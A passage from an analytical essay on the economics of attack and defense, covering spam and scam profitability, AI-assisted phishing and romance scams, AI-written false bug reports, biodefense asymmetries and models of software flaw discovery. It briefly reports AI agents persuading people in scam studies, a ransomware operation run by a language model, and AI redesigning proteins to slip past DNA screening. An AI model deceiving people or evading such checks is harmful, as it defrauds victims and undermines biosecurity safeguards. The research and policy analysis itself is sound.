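The 28 orders, one for every 12.4 million emails, would have brought in about $2,730, or less than $8 per million emails. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, so a pharmacy that paid this rate would have spent over $25,000, about ten times its revenue. To break even, it would have needed one sale per 1.2 million emails, even if the pills cost nothing.

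The business could still be profitable for somebody who already controlled the hijacked computers, because each extra email then cost almost nothing. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were working directly with the pharmacy. The researchers' experiment covered only about 1.5 percent of the network. Scaling the result to the whole network, and assuming that it sent pharmacy spam every day, gives revenue of about $3.5 million a year. Because the estimate rests on only 28 sales, random variation alone could put the true figure between about $2.3 million and $5.1 million.

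Most of the harm came from the emails that failed. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year in wasted time, filters and servers, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. The identity above misses this, because it counts only successes. When failed attempts are costly too, it needs another term:

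expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × (chance of success × harm per success + cost of handling an attempt)

If the handling cost is one cent and an attacker makes 100 million attempts, the victims lose $1 million even if every attempt fails.

### Why scammers screen their victims

Sending a message takes little effort, but an advance-fee scammer also has to talk to everybody who replies. The scammer promises a large sum of money and asks for a series of payments to release it, which may take weeks of correspondence. Many recipients reply but stop before paying anything. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in a 2012 paper that scammers say they are from Nigeria, a story many people recognize as a fraud, because it puts off those who would eventually become suspicious. The scammer can then spend time only on the people most likely to pay.

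Herley treats this as a problem of false positives. Let d be the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them, t the share of those people who reply, and f the share of everybody else who replies. If the scammer gains G from each victim and loses C on each reply that leads nowhere, then

profit per person contacted = d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C

Suppose a scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 would pay $2,000 each, and each conversation that yields no payment costs $20 in labor. A plausible email gets replies from 80 of those 100 people and from 2 percent of everyone else. An absurd email gets replies from only 30 of the 100, but from just 0.01 percent of everyone else.

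| Email | Victims | Fruitless conversations | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at $0.10 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 80 | 19,998 | −$240,000 | $158,000 |
| Absurd | 30 | 100 | $58,000 | $60,000 |

At $20 per conversation, the scammer does better with the absurd email even though it loses more than half of the victims. The cost of labor therefore protects people a more patient fraudster could have deceived. It also limits which frauds are worth attempting. When potential victims are rare, the scammer must screen more strictly, so the number of people defrauded falls faster than the number who are vulnerable.

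The last column shows the results if software can hold the conversations for ten cents each. The plausible email becomes the better choice, and the number of victims rises from 30 to 80 with the same number of emails. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier made this argument in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. On this view, AI matters more for answering the replies than for writing the first email, which was already nearly free.

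### What AI changes

There is now some experimental support for this. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, studied romance scams in which the fraudster builds a relationship before proposing an investment. Interviews with 145 people who had worked in the industry suggested that 87 percent of the labor was structured conversation. The researchers then had 22 participants chat for a week with a human and with an AI agent, without telling them that one was a machine. When asked to install a harmless app, 10 of the 22 agreed for the AI agent and 4 for the human. The sample is tiny, and installing an app is a much smaller request than handing over one's savings, but an AI agent would change the economics of these scams even if it only did about as well as people for less money.

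AI also makes it easy to personalize the first message. In an experiment that Fred Heiding and colleagues published in late 2024, AI tools searched for public information about each target and wrote a phishing email based on it. Of the recipients, 54 percent clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for generic spam. The experiment had only 101 participants, split into four groups, and they had signed up for a study involving emails. In a 2025 test with Reuters, Heiding sent chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11 percent clicked.

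Both rates measure clicks, and a click is only the first step toward losing money. The comparison with human experts matters more than the absolute rate. Spear phishing, meaning phishing written for a particular person, used to cost too much to use on anyone but valuable targets. If software writes these messages as well as human experts do, an attacker can send them in the volume of spam with a success rate closer to that of a targeted attack. Attempts per actor and the chance of success, two terms in the identity, would then no longer have to trade off against each other.

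Voice cloning does something similar for telephone fraud. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the clones only about 60 percent of the time. A parent who gets a panicked call that seems to come from their child has less reason to be on guard than someone in a listening test, but can hang up and call the child back.

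Evidence of how attackers use AI suggests that it has mostly added speed and volume so far. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed abuse reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that attackers used language models to gather information, write and debug malware, and produce phishing messages, but rarely to carry out new kinds of attack. These reports cover only abuse that the companies noticed on their own services. The paper also describes a ransomware operation from July 2026 as the first documented case that a language model carried out entirely, so extortion may also be starting to require less human labor.

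Official fraud figures are large and rising, but they don't show how much of the increase comes from AI. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The FBI's report on 2025, published in April 2026, counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of roughly $893 million, or about 4 percent of total losses. The true share could be much higher, because victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote the email that fooled them. But some of these frauds would have happened without AI, so even a perfect count of AI-related cases wouldn't measure the harm that AI added.

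The US Federal Trade Commission received 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024, about the same as the year before, according to figures it published in March 2025. But the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 percent, and reported losses rose by a quarter to $12.5 billion. This looks more like an increase in the chance of success than in the number of attempts. However, most people don't report failed attempts, so attempts could have increased a lot without changing these figures.

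### Reports that take seconds to write and hours to check

Almost all the harm from false bug reports comes from the work of handling them. Many software projects invite the public to report security flaws, and some pay a bounty for each real one. A language model can write a detailed report about a flaw that doesn't exist, with plausible function names and a proposed fix. The sender often just hopes to be paid and may even believe the report, so this kind of misuse can happen with little intent to harm.

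Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that billions of devices use. In July 2025 he wrote that about a fifth of the security reports curl received that year were AI "slop," and that only about 5 percent of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. Three or four members of a small team worked on each report, each spending half an hour to three hours, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. If the sender spent 30 seconds, the defenders spent 180 to 1,440 times as long.

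The team couldn't ignore suspicious reports, because missing one real flaw could expose a huge number of users. It had to find the few true reports among many false ones, so here the defender faced the sorting problem that Herley describes for attackers. A scammer can discourage unpromising replies with a silly story, but a software project that discourages reports may drive away the people it most needs to hear from.

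Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for careless reports, though this also removed a reward for careful ones. Meanwhile, AI tools were becoming useful to people who checked their results. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher using them sent the project a long list of suspected problems that led to dozens of fixes. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg said he was getting fewer worthless reports but a very large number overall, many of them very good, and that they took up hours of his day. Better AI had lowered the share of false reports but not the workload, because the team has to fix real flaws as well as read about them.

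### What limits the damage

A thousandfold increase in messages can cause less than a thousandfold increase in harm, because people have limited attention, stolen money has to pass through a payment system, and filters block most bulk messages. Herley and Dinei Florêncio argued in 2008 that phishers are like fishermen who share a limited stock of fish. Once there are enough of them, an additional phisher mostly takes victims from the others, so total losses barely rise. In the identity, the chance of success falls as the number of attempts grows.

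Payment channels were a bottleneck for the spam business. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the email to the purchase and found that a few banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the drugs, software and imitation goods it advertised. Spammers could replace a blocked web address within minutes, but a merchant who lost its bank took much longer to replace it. Defenders could therefore do more by pressuring those banks than by chasing millions of messages.

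British figures suggest that payment controls can also limit direct fraud. According to the industry body UK Finance, cases in which criminals tricked people into sending a bank payment fell by 20 percent in 2024. Banks had improved their checks, and from October they had to reimburse most victims. But total losses fell by only 2 percent, because the average loss per case rose by almost a quarter. The controls apparently stopped many small frauds and fewer large ones.

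Criminals can sometimes avoid the bottleneck by taking payment in cryptocurrency, which banks usually can't reverse. Cryptocurrency was involved in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI for 2024. The spam pharmacies couldn't easily switch to it because their customers wanted to pay by card. A romance scammer, however, can spend weeks teaching a victim to buy cryptocurrency, and AI reduces the work this takes.

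Filters block most unwanted messages but don't cap the number that get through. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. If a filter lets through one message in 1,000, sending 1,000 times as many cancels out its effect, unless the extra volume makes the messages easier to recognize. With bulk spam it does, because the messages resemble each other. Messages that AI writes individually may not become easier to recognize from their text, but filters also check the sender's address and history.

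Attention is a stronger limit for ordinary synthetic content. The music service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new uploads, but that these made up only around 0.5 percent of listening. The marketing company Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web by late 2024, but that humans wrote 86 percent of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. Graphite relied on software that guesses whether a text is AI-generated, so its figures are uncertain. Still, both cases suggest that making content easier to produce doesn't get it an audience.

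A fraudster may not need a human audience. Deezer judged that up to 70 percent of the plays of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent, with automated accounts playing them to collect royalties. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with taking more than $10 million in this way. They said that he had spread the plays across hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs so that no single song would be played often enough to attract suspicion.

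Some synthetic content also does harm without persuading anyone. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that the Grok chatbot had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, many of them altered photographs of real people. The person in such a picture suffers even if few others see it, so the public's limited attention offers little protection. Because one company ran the service, it could restrict it, and did so after a public outcry. A company can't do this with image models that people run on their own computers.

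Corsi and colleagues argue that defending against deepfakes generally takes more coordination than making them. The fraud evidence only partly fits this. Persuading a few banks to stop serving spam merchants took some coordination, but far less than teaching every email user to recognize spam would have. The damage that low-effort attempts can do depends largely on whether they all have to pass through a few points that someone controls. Pharmacies that advertised by email had to use a few banks, whereas each false bug report goes directly to the small team that has to read it.

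## What one cheap attack costs to defend against: biology

Bulk email has to pass through filters and banks, but a contagious pathogen meets no such bottleneck once it is loose. Anyone who catches it can pass it on, so a single release may force a government to protect its whole population. The defender's burden is what that protection takes: how many threats it must cover, how quickly, at what price, and with how many failures. Some of the price recurs for every threat and some doesn't:

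burden = shared cost + number of threats × cost per threat

A vaccine against one virus adds to the cost per threat, but the cost of a respirator is shared across threats because it filters out any airborne virus. Much of the disagreement about biology is over how far defenders can rely on shared defenses.

### RAND's five asymmetries

Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organization, argue that biology favors attackers in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (August 2025). They identify five asymmetries, which Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) and Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* summarize.

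| Asymmetry | Favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attackers | A pathogen spreads on its own, while people have to develop, test, make and distribute a vaccine |
| Cost | Attackers | Making one dangerous sample is far cheaper than making billions of doses and maintaining stockpiles |
| Threat surface | Attackers | An attacker picks one of over 1,500 known human pathogens, or a new variant, while defenders must prepare for all of them |
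| Tolerance for failure | Attackers | An attacker can fail and try again, but one pandemic that gets through could be a catastrophe |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defenders | Defenders have more money and facilities and can work openly |

The count of four to one doesn't measure the size of the advantage, because the asymmetries overlap. A large number of possible threats is a burden mainly when each needs its own countermeasure. Speed matters most for agents that spread between people, because with other agents the number of victims soon stops growing. The figure of 1,500 overstates the problem, since most of those pathogens can't cause a pandemic. Engineered variants make the problem worse, however, because no list can include them all.

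The defenders' one advantage may be shrinking. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use a leading AI model. The Commission also warns that companies' screening of DNA orders is becoming less reliable, because AI can redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software misses them. The researchers who showed this in 2025 did not make the proteins, and they first warned the suppliers so that the companies could update their software.

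AI companies can try to preserve the advantage by choosing who gets their tools. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. But Anthropic doesn't offer such capabilities to the public in its most capable model. Such a restriction works only until an open-weight model can do the same job.

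Tolerance for failure depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a group keeps trying until it succeeds or the police stop it. If each attempt succeeds with chance s, and each failure gets the group caught with chance c, then

chance of ever succeeding = s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − c))

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success (s), a group that keeps trying and is never caught eventually succeeds. If each failure carries a 20 percent risk of capture, the group's chance of ever succeeding falls to 21 percent, and at a 50 percent risk it falls to about 10 percent. Good policing therefore removes most of the advantage a single group gains from repeated attempts. With ten such groups, however, the chance that at least one succeeds is 90 percent at a 20 percent risk of capture and 63 percent at a 50 percent risk.

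### Why a fast vaccine can still be too late

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the speed asymmetry by calculating when a new, lethal airborne pathogen would have infected half of the 16 million vital workers in the United States. The calculation starts with one infected person in the country and assumes that infections double every 3.43 days, an estimate for China's Hubei province just after the strict lockdown of January 2020.

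days = doubling time × log₂(final infections / initial infections)

= 3.43 × log₂(8,000,000 / 1) ≈ 79

A vaccine would reach everyone 130 days after the first death, if the government met its goals of developing one in 100 days and producing enough doses in another 30. Half of the vital workers would already be infected seven weeks before that. Faster detection can't close this gap, because Patel and colleagues already assume that doctors recognize the threat almost at once.

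Slowing the spread could close the gap. The same formula implies that the halfway point would move to day 130 if infections doubled every 5.7 days instead of every 3.4. An attacker could shorten the time again by infecting more people at the start. If infections double every 3.4 days, each tenfold increase in the number of people first infected brings the halfway point forward by about 11 days.

The model is simple, and its errors bias its results in different directions. A real outbreak slows as fewer people are left to infect, but a real government would respond more slowly than the one in the model, and some workers would stay home out of fear. Patel and colleagues also assume that a vaccine is possible, though they note that many pathogens still lack an effective one after decades of effort.

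Covid-19 gives some evidence from a real outbreak. *The New Bioweapons* (Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, 2024) compares the pandemic to a penetration test, in which a company hires hackers to attack its own computers, and concludes that humanity failed. By the end of 2022, three in four Americans had caught the virus. After China ended its strict controls that December, more than a billion people there caught it in six weeks. The paper attributes the relatively modest death toll mainly to the virus's low lethality.

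That verdict is fair if the goal was to prevent infection, but the defense did better at preventing deaths. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines saved between 14 million and 20 million lives in their first year of use. A more lethal virus would make late vaccines much less useful, but it would also give people a stronger reason to avoid each other.

### The $100,000 virus and the billion-dollar vaccine

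People often illustrate the gap in cost between attack and defense by saying that it takes about $100,000 to recreate a dangerous virus and more than $1 billion to develop a vaccine. Jason Matheny, who heads RAND, gave similar figures to Nicholas Kristof for a *New York Times* column, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Artificial intelligence may save us or may construct viruses to kill us*. Kristof reports Matheny's conclusion that developing a virus that could kill millions might now cost less than $100,000 with AI, while a new vaccine or antiviral drug could cost billions.

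The lower figure matches the reported cost of a Canadian project that recreated an extinct animal virus, and it probably comes from there. The project, which became public in 2017, was quite different from an attack. An experienced university team did the work openly, in an existing laboratory, and the virus isn't known to harm people. The reported cost leaves out the laboratory, the team's years of training, the cost of secrecy and everything an attacker would have to do after making a virus.

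Copying a known virus is also easier than developing a more dangerous one. Matheny says a pathogen that could kill hundreds of millions would cost no more to create than one that could kill hundreds of thousands. Montague would disagree, since he thinks making an agent spread is by far the hardest step.

The vaccine figure is easier to support. In *Scientists have estimated the cost of stopping 11 diseases*, Higgins reports an estimate from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. CEPI estimated that a vaccine against every one of the 11 would cost at least $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion in total, or roughly $250 million to $340 million per disease. This covers development only through early trials of whether a vaccine works. Large final trials and factories cost extra, so a total above $1 billion per disease is plausible.

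Even $1 billion leaves out the cost of making and delivering the doses, as well as the deaths and economic losses before they arrive. But a vaccine can also protect against natural outbreaks and later attacks with the same virus, so charging its whole cost to one attack is misleading. The table shows how much these choices affect the comparison. All its inputs are invented except the two figures from the original comparison.

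| Assumption | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | $100,000 | $1 billion | 1:10,000 |
| Only one attempt in 100 succeeds | $10 million | $1 billion | 1:100 |
| The vaccine also helps in nine other outbreaks | $10 million | $100 million | 1:10 |
| Every attempt succeeds, and the defender vaccinates 8 billion people at $10 each | $100,000 | $81 billion | 1:810,000 |

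All four ratios favor the attacker, but the largest is 81,000 times the smallest. They mostly compare an attacker's spending with the fixed cost of a defense that can last for years, so none of them is a true cost-exchange ratio.

Defense can be a good investment even when it costs much more than the attack. Economists estimate that future pandemics will cost the world an average of more than $700 billion a year. In their model, spending $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterward would provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months. Even a small reduction in pandemic losses would cover that spending.

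A weak attack can be expensive for the defender too. In 2001, anthrax mailed in letters killed five people in the United States. Over the next decade, the US government spent about $60 billion on biodefense, though the money also improved public health services and prepared the country for other threats.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei thinks the world has so far been safe partly because few people have both the ability and the motive to cause a biological catastrophe. Someone with the ability is probably highly educated, with a stable life and a promising career to lose. Schneier makes a similar point about doctors and poison. Amodei fears that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive but lack the skill and discipline.

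He worries more about a model guiding an average person through weeks or months of work than about one giving out facts. The model would help whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps people with their computers. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Laboratory trials with novices have not shown such a clear gain, although models have improved since those trials.

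Amodei thinks the best objection is that would-be killers may not want to use biology even if they can. The work takes patience, the attacker might become infected, and a disease doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become widely possible. But he calls this reluctance "very flimsy protection," because motives can change and some terrorists are willing to plan for years. He sees a serious risk that, given enough people and enough years, there will be a major attack that could kill millions.

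Amodei expects much of the damage from an outbreak to come before any response, so he would rely mainly on prevention for now, though he also supports air purification, protective equipment and faster vaccines. Anthropic runs software that blocks answers related to biological weapons, and for some models this software accounts for nearly 5 percent of the running cost. A competitor could save that money by leaving the software out, so Amodei thinks laws may be necessary.

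He also supports mandatory screening of DNA orders. In a study he cites, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that included genetic material from a historic pandemic virus. This suggests that the attacker's advantage comes partly from weak rules, which governments could change without new science.

Amodei's argument is stronger for defenses that people have to organize after an outbreak begins than for those already in place. Moulange, who agrees that biology favors attackers, argues that some technologies still help only the defender, such as tools for tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. He contrasts these with protein design, which helps both sides about equally. He thinks such neutral technologies aren't enough in a field that already favors attackers.

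### Respirators, clean air and early warning

A respirator can protect its wearer from a virus that nobody has identified. Patel and colleagues model a room where infected and healthy people work together, and find that the number of pathogens each worker inhales is proportional to

1 / (Pᵢ × Pₒ × λ)

Here Pᵢ is the factor by which a respirator reduces what its wearer inhales, Pₒ is the factor by which it reduces what an infected wearer breathes out, and λ is the rate at which the room's air loses pathogens. Because the terms multiply, respirators that provide tenfold protection in each direction reduce exposure 100-fold if everyone wears them. Tripling λ reduces exposure only threefold, but cleaning the air still helps when people take off their respirators to eat.

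For their fast-spreading pathogen, Patel and colleagues recommend enough reusable rubber half-masks for all vital workers, with filters for exhaled air. They also recommend air cleaning equivalent to 2.5 air changes per hour in vital workplaces. In a well-mixed room, that removes or inactivates about 92 percent of the airborne pathogens in an hour, if no more enter the air. A portable cleaner that filters 500 cubic meters of air per hour could do this in an 80-square-meter room with a 2.5-meter ceiling.

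ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis finding that disposable N95 masks would not keep indoor workers safe from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 flu. It recommends better respirators, including reusable ones. But American regulators assign disposable masks and reusable half-masks the same protection factor of 10, and the measured factors for both average between 100 and 1,000 in simulated work. How well a mask fits in practice may therefore matter more than its type.

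The savings from reuse are clearer. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) describes a model-based estimate that during a severe pandemic, health workers would need more than six million disposable masks for every million people in the population. Slightly more than 10,000 reusable respirators could replace them.

If a respirator with spare filters costs $50, equipping 16 million vital workers would cost $800 million. That is less than the vaccine's $1 billion cost, and the same stockpile would work against many airborne pathogens. The $50 price is an assumption and leaves out storage, training and replacement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* argues that steady government demand could lead to cheaper models that last longer in storage and don't need fit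 testing.

This plan would fail if a pathogen spread before people felt ill and nobody knew when to put the respirators on. Patel and colleagues therefore propose searching for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater from ten major international airports and in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Searching the wastewater alone would mean reading 145 billion short pieces of genetic material every day. If each sequencing run reads 25 billion pieces and uses $16,000 of supplies, this would take about six runs a day and cost $35 million a year, plus the cost of machines and staff.

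A smaller American program already tests international travelers and aircraft wastewater. According to *The Defender's Advantage*, a 2026 essay by aghuff, the program had enrolled more than a million travelers by January 2026, and it reported a new variant of seasonal flu seven days before anyone else did. If infections double every 3.43 days, a response that begins a week sooner faces about a quarter as many cases. But a lead over other public reports on a familiar virus doesn't show how quickly the program would notice an engineered pathogen.

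Patel and colleagues conclude that physical defenses against their scenarios are plausible and feasible for a single government. They are less certain about defending against a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment, which would require sealed shelters with filtered air. They recommend building and testing prototypes for that case. All their results also assume near-perfect cooperation, and respirators don't protect people if they stay in a warehouse or workers refuse to wear them.

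### Vaccines that start from a common design

In an essay, aghuff argues that defenders have an advantage in speed and generality. Attackers have to start each plot from scratch, while defenders can build systems that work against threats they haven't seen yet. For example, developers can change the genetic instructions in an mRNA vaccine and keep most of the manufacturing process the same. The first volunteer received Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine about 65 days after scientists published the virus's genome.

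The whole process took 326 days for the first Covid-19 vaccines, and CEPI wants to reduce this to 100. It cites an Imperial College London model in which meeting that target would have prevented about 8.3 million Covid-19 deaths and saved $1.4 trillion by the end of 2021. The estimate is probably too high, as aghuff points out, because the model assumes that the vaccines would have blocked transmission for longer than they did. Delivering vaccines also takes time. An estimated 445,000 people died of Covid-19 in January 2021, when vaccination had just begun, according to CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*.

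Changing the instructions quickly doesn't guarantee that the vaccine will keep working. In American children and adolescents, protection against hospitalization for Covid-19 fell from 52 percent in the first four months after a dose to 19 percent after a year. The method is more promising against a pathogen that changes slowly. An attacker might choose one that changes quickly, but would then have less control over what it became.

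Defenders' investments carry over to the next threat, but attackers' knowledge can too, because scientific papers and AI models remain available to the next group even if the police catch the last one. The defender's systems also need continuous funding. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that the technology had more risks than benefits for respiratory viruses. The essay calls this partly reasonable because such viruses change quickly, but says the cuts also weaken the country's ability to make vaccines for other threats.

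### Secrecy and the rarity of attacks

Attackers also face obstacles, aghuff argues, because a group that wants to cause large-scale harm has to get past DNA screening, recruit people who won't inform on it or make serious mistakes, and produce and deliver the agent undetected. A defender can work openly, ask for help and publish its failures. The need for secrecy is much of the reason Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a working biological weapon despite having money.

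The threat of getting caught afterward also deters some attackers. Moulange thinks better forensic tools would strengthen this effect, because they could link an engineered pathogen to its source well enough to convince a court. They would do little to deter an attacker who expects to die. Investigations can also be slow, and the FBI took almost seven years to identify Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, as the person it believed had sent the anthrax letters.

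Few biological attacks have succeeded, which is evidence that they are not easy. But this record doesn't rule out a substantial risk of a rare catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 6 percent a year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 50 years. The record also comes from a period when the necessary skills were scarce, and Amodei argues that AI is changing this.

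### What would change the verdict

With today's stockpiles, biology favors an attacker who already has a contagious new pathogen and wants to infect as many people as possible. The case for an attacker's advantage is weaker if the agent doesn't spread. It is also weaker if the attacker wants to stop essential services, because protecting 16 million essential workers is much cheaper than protecting everyone. Separately, it is uncertain whether many attackers could obtain such a pathogen.

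The verdict for essential services would shift toward defenders if a country stocked enough respirators and a large exercise showed that workers could wear them through full shifts. In the fast scenario, respirators and clean air would have to lengthen the doubling time to at least 5.7 days, or vaccines would have to reach everyone in under 79 days, though some combination of the two would also work. Much of the equipment's performance could be tested during outbreaks of ordinary respiratory disease, since the same equipment works against different airborne viruses.

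Evidence about attackers could move the verdict the other way. Amodei's fear would be much better supported if novices could complete a whole sequence of harmless laboratory tasks with AI but not without it, or if police began to uncover more competent plots by small groups. Repeated failures at the same practical step, even with good advice from AI, would support Montague instead.

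## Whether more investment helps attackers or defenders: software flaws

Developers can remove a flaw from a program, which doctors can't do with a dangerous virus in nature. Once users install the fix, nobody can use that flaw against them. Attackers and defenders therefore race to find the same flaws, and AI speeds up the search for both.

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when both sides search harder, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their main example is a model of zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix them don't.

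### A race to find the same flaws

Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker spends A units of effort looking for them, the defender spends D, and each unit finds one flaw on average. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker keeps only the flaws that the defender missed. The expected number of zero-days is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of flaws that the defender missed, which is also the chance that any one of the attacker's finds is still secret. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

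| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance that the defender missed each one | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When each side spends 2 units, an extra unit from the attacker gives it 0.8 more zero-days, while one from the defender removes only 0.2. At 8 units, these numbers are reversed. The two effects are equal at 5 units, when each side has found half of the flaws.

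The ratio-for-success follows the same curve. If the defender puts in 2 units of effort, the attacker needs 1.25 units to expect one zero-day. The attacker needs 2 units if the defender puts in 5, and 5 units if the defender puts in 8. The defender's effort divided by the attacker's is therefore 1.6, then 2.5, then 1.6.

The number of zero-days peaks when the defender has found half of the flaws, as long as the attacker spends no more than twice as much as the defender.

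### Gaps and saturation

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain the curve by two mechanisms. When both sides put in little effort, each finds a few flaws at random. These are rarely the same flaws, so the attacker can exploit ones the defender missed. As effort increases, the defender eventually covers nearly every point where an attack could succeed.

More investment by both sides can also shift the advantage from attacker to defender on a battlefield. In one model of an invasion, the defender spreads its army evenly along a border with ten possible crossing points, while the attacker concentrates its army at a few of them. Each defending unit can stop two attacking units, and the attacker can usefully send at most 1 unit to any point. If each side has 2 units, the attacker sends 1 unit to each of two points, where it faces 0.2 units, and a total of 1.2 units get through. If each side has 5 units,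 the defender has 0.5 units at every point and no attackers get through.

This pattern holds only if the defender can completely stop an attack at any point it fully covers, and can cover every point. Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because a defender can't fill the sky with interceptors. In the missile model described earlier, growth in investment on both sides therefore always helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it possible, but far from certain, that defensive drones could achieve saturation, since the drones can hover around a target and fight several attackers in turn.

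### Whether flaws run out

Saturation is possible only if the number of flaws is finite. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a more general version of this for AI systems, and the reasoning also applies to ordinary software. Suppose that each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given flaw that remains, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. Then

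chance that any flaw remains after t rounds ≤ N × (1 − ε)ᵗ

With 1,000 flaws and a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, it takes about 1,000 rounds to be 95 percent sure that none remain. With 10,000 flaws it takes only about 1,200. The number of flaws matters much less than how hard the hardest one is to find. If the chance of finding that flaw in a round is 0.01 percent, reaching the same confidence takes about 100 times as long.

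Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula also assumes that no effort is wasted. If each unit of effort instead turns up one of the ten flaws at random, including flaws that the same side already knows, the attacker is left with an average of 2.3 zero-days, rather than none, when each side puts in 10 units. The average falls to 1.1 at 20 units each and 0.4 at 30. The number of zero-days still rises and then falls as both sides invest more, but bringing it close to zero takes much more effort.

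The model also leaves out the new flaws that developers keep adding. If developers add 100 a month and defenders find a tenth of the existing flaws each month, the number of remaining flaws settles at 1,000. Doubling the share that defenders find cuts that number to 500 but does not eliminate the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win decisively only if they find most flaws faster than developers add new ones.

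Some developers think this is starting to happen. In *Significant raise of reports*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) quotes another commenter who suspects that people now report bugs faster than programmers write them, and so may be clearing a long backlog. The comment adds that developers would have to check new code just as carefully before accepting it. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and AI also helps people write far more software, which gives attackers and defenders more code to search.

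### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether looking for flaws helps defenders. As Garfinkel and Dafoe summarize his argument, attackers are unlikely to have found the particular flaw that a defender finds, so fixing it hinders attackers very little. More investment by both sides would then strongly favor attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when effort is low, but not when defenders can find most of the flaws.

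In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile in a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws reported to software developers and estimated that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

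RAND's figure fits the model better because it measures how often defenders find flaws that someone else is keeping secret. People who report bugs may also tend to look in the same places. In the model, the rediscovery rate equals the share of flaws that defenders have found. Doubling both sides' effort would increase the number of zero-days by 88 percent if that rate is 5.7 percent, and by 50 percent if it is 20 percent. By either estimate, the software of that time was on the part of the curve where more investment helps attackers.

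These calculations assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use the same tool and find the same five of the ten flaws, the attacker has no zero-days instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human researchers do in the flaws they find, which would favor defenders even before saturation. A defender with a better AI model than the attacker's may find nearly everything the attacker's model can. But attackers have a reason to look for flaws that common tools miss.

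The rate of rediscovery could also show how close defenders are to saturation. If one team finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 20 of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. Together the teams have found 160 flaws, or 40 percent of that total. But if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, this method underestimates the total and makes the program look safer than it is.

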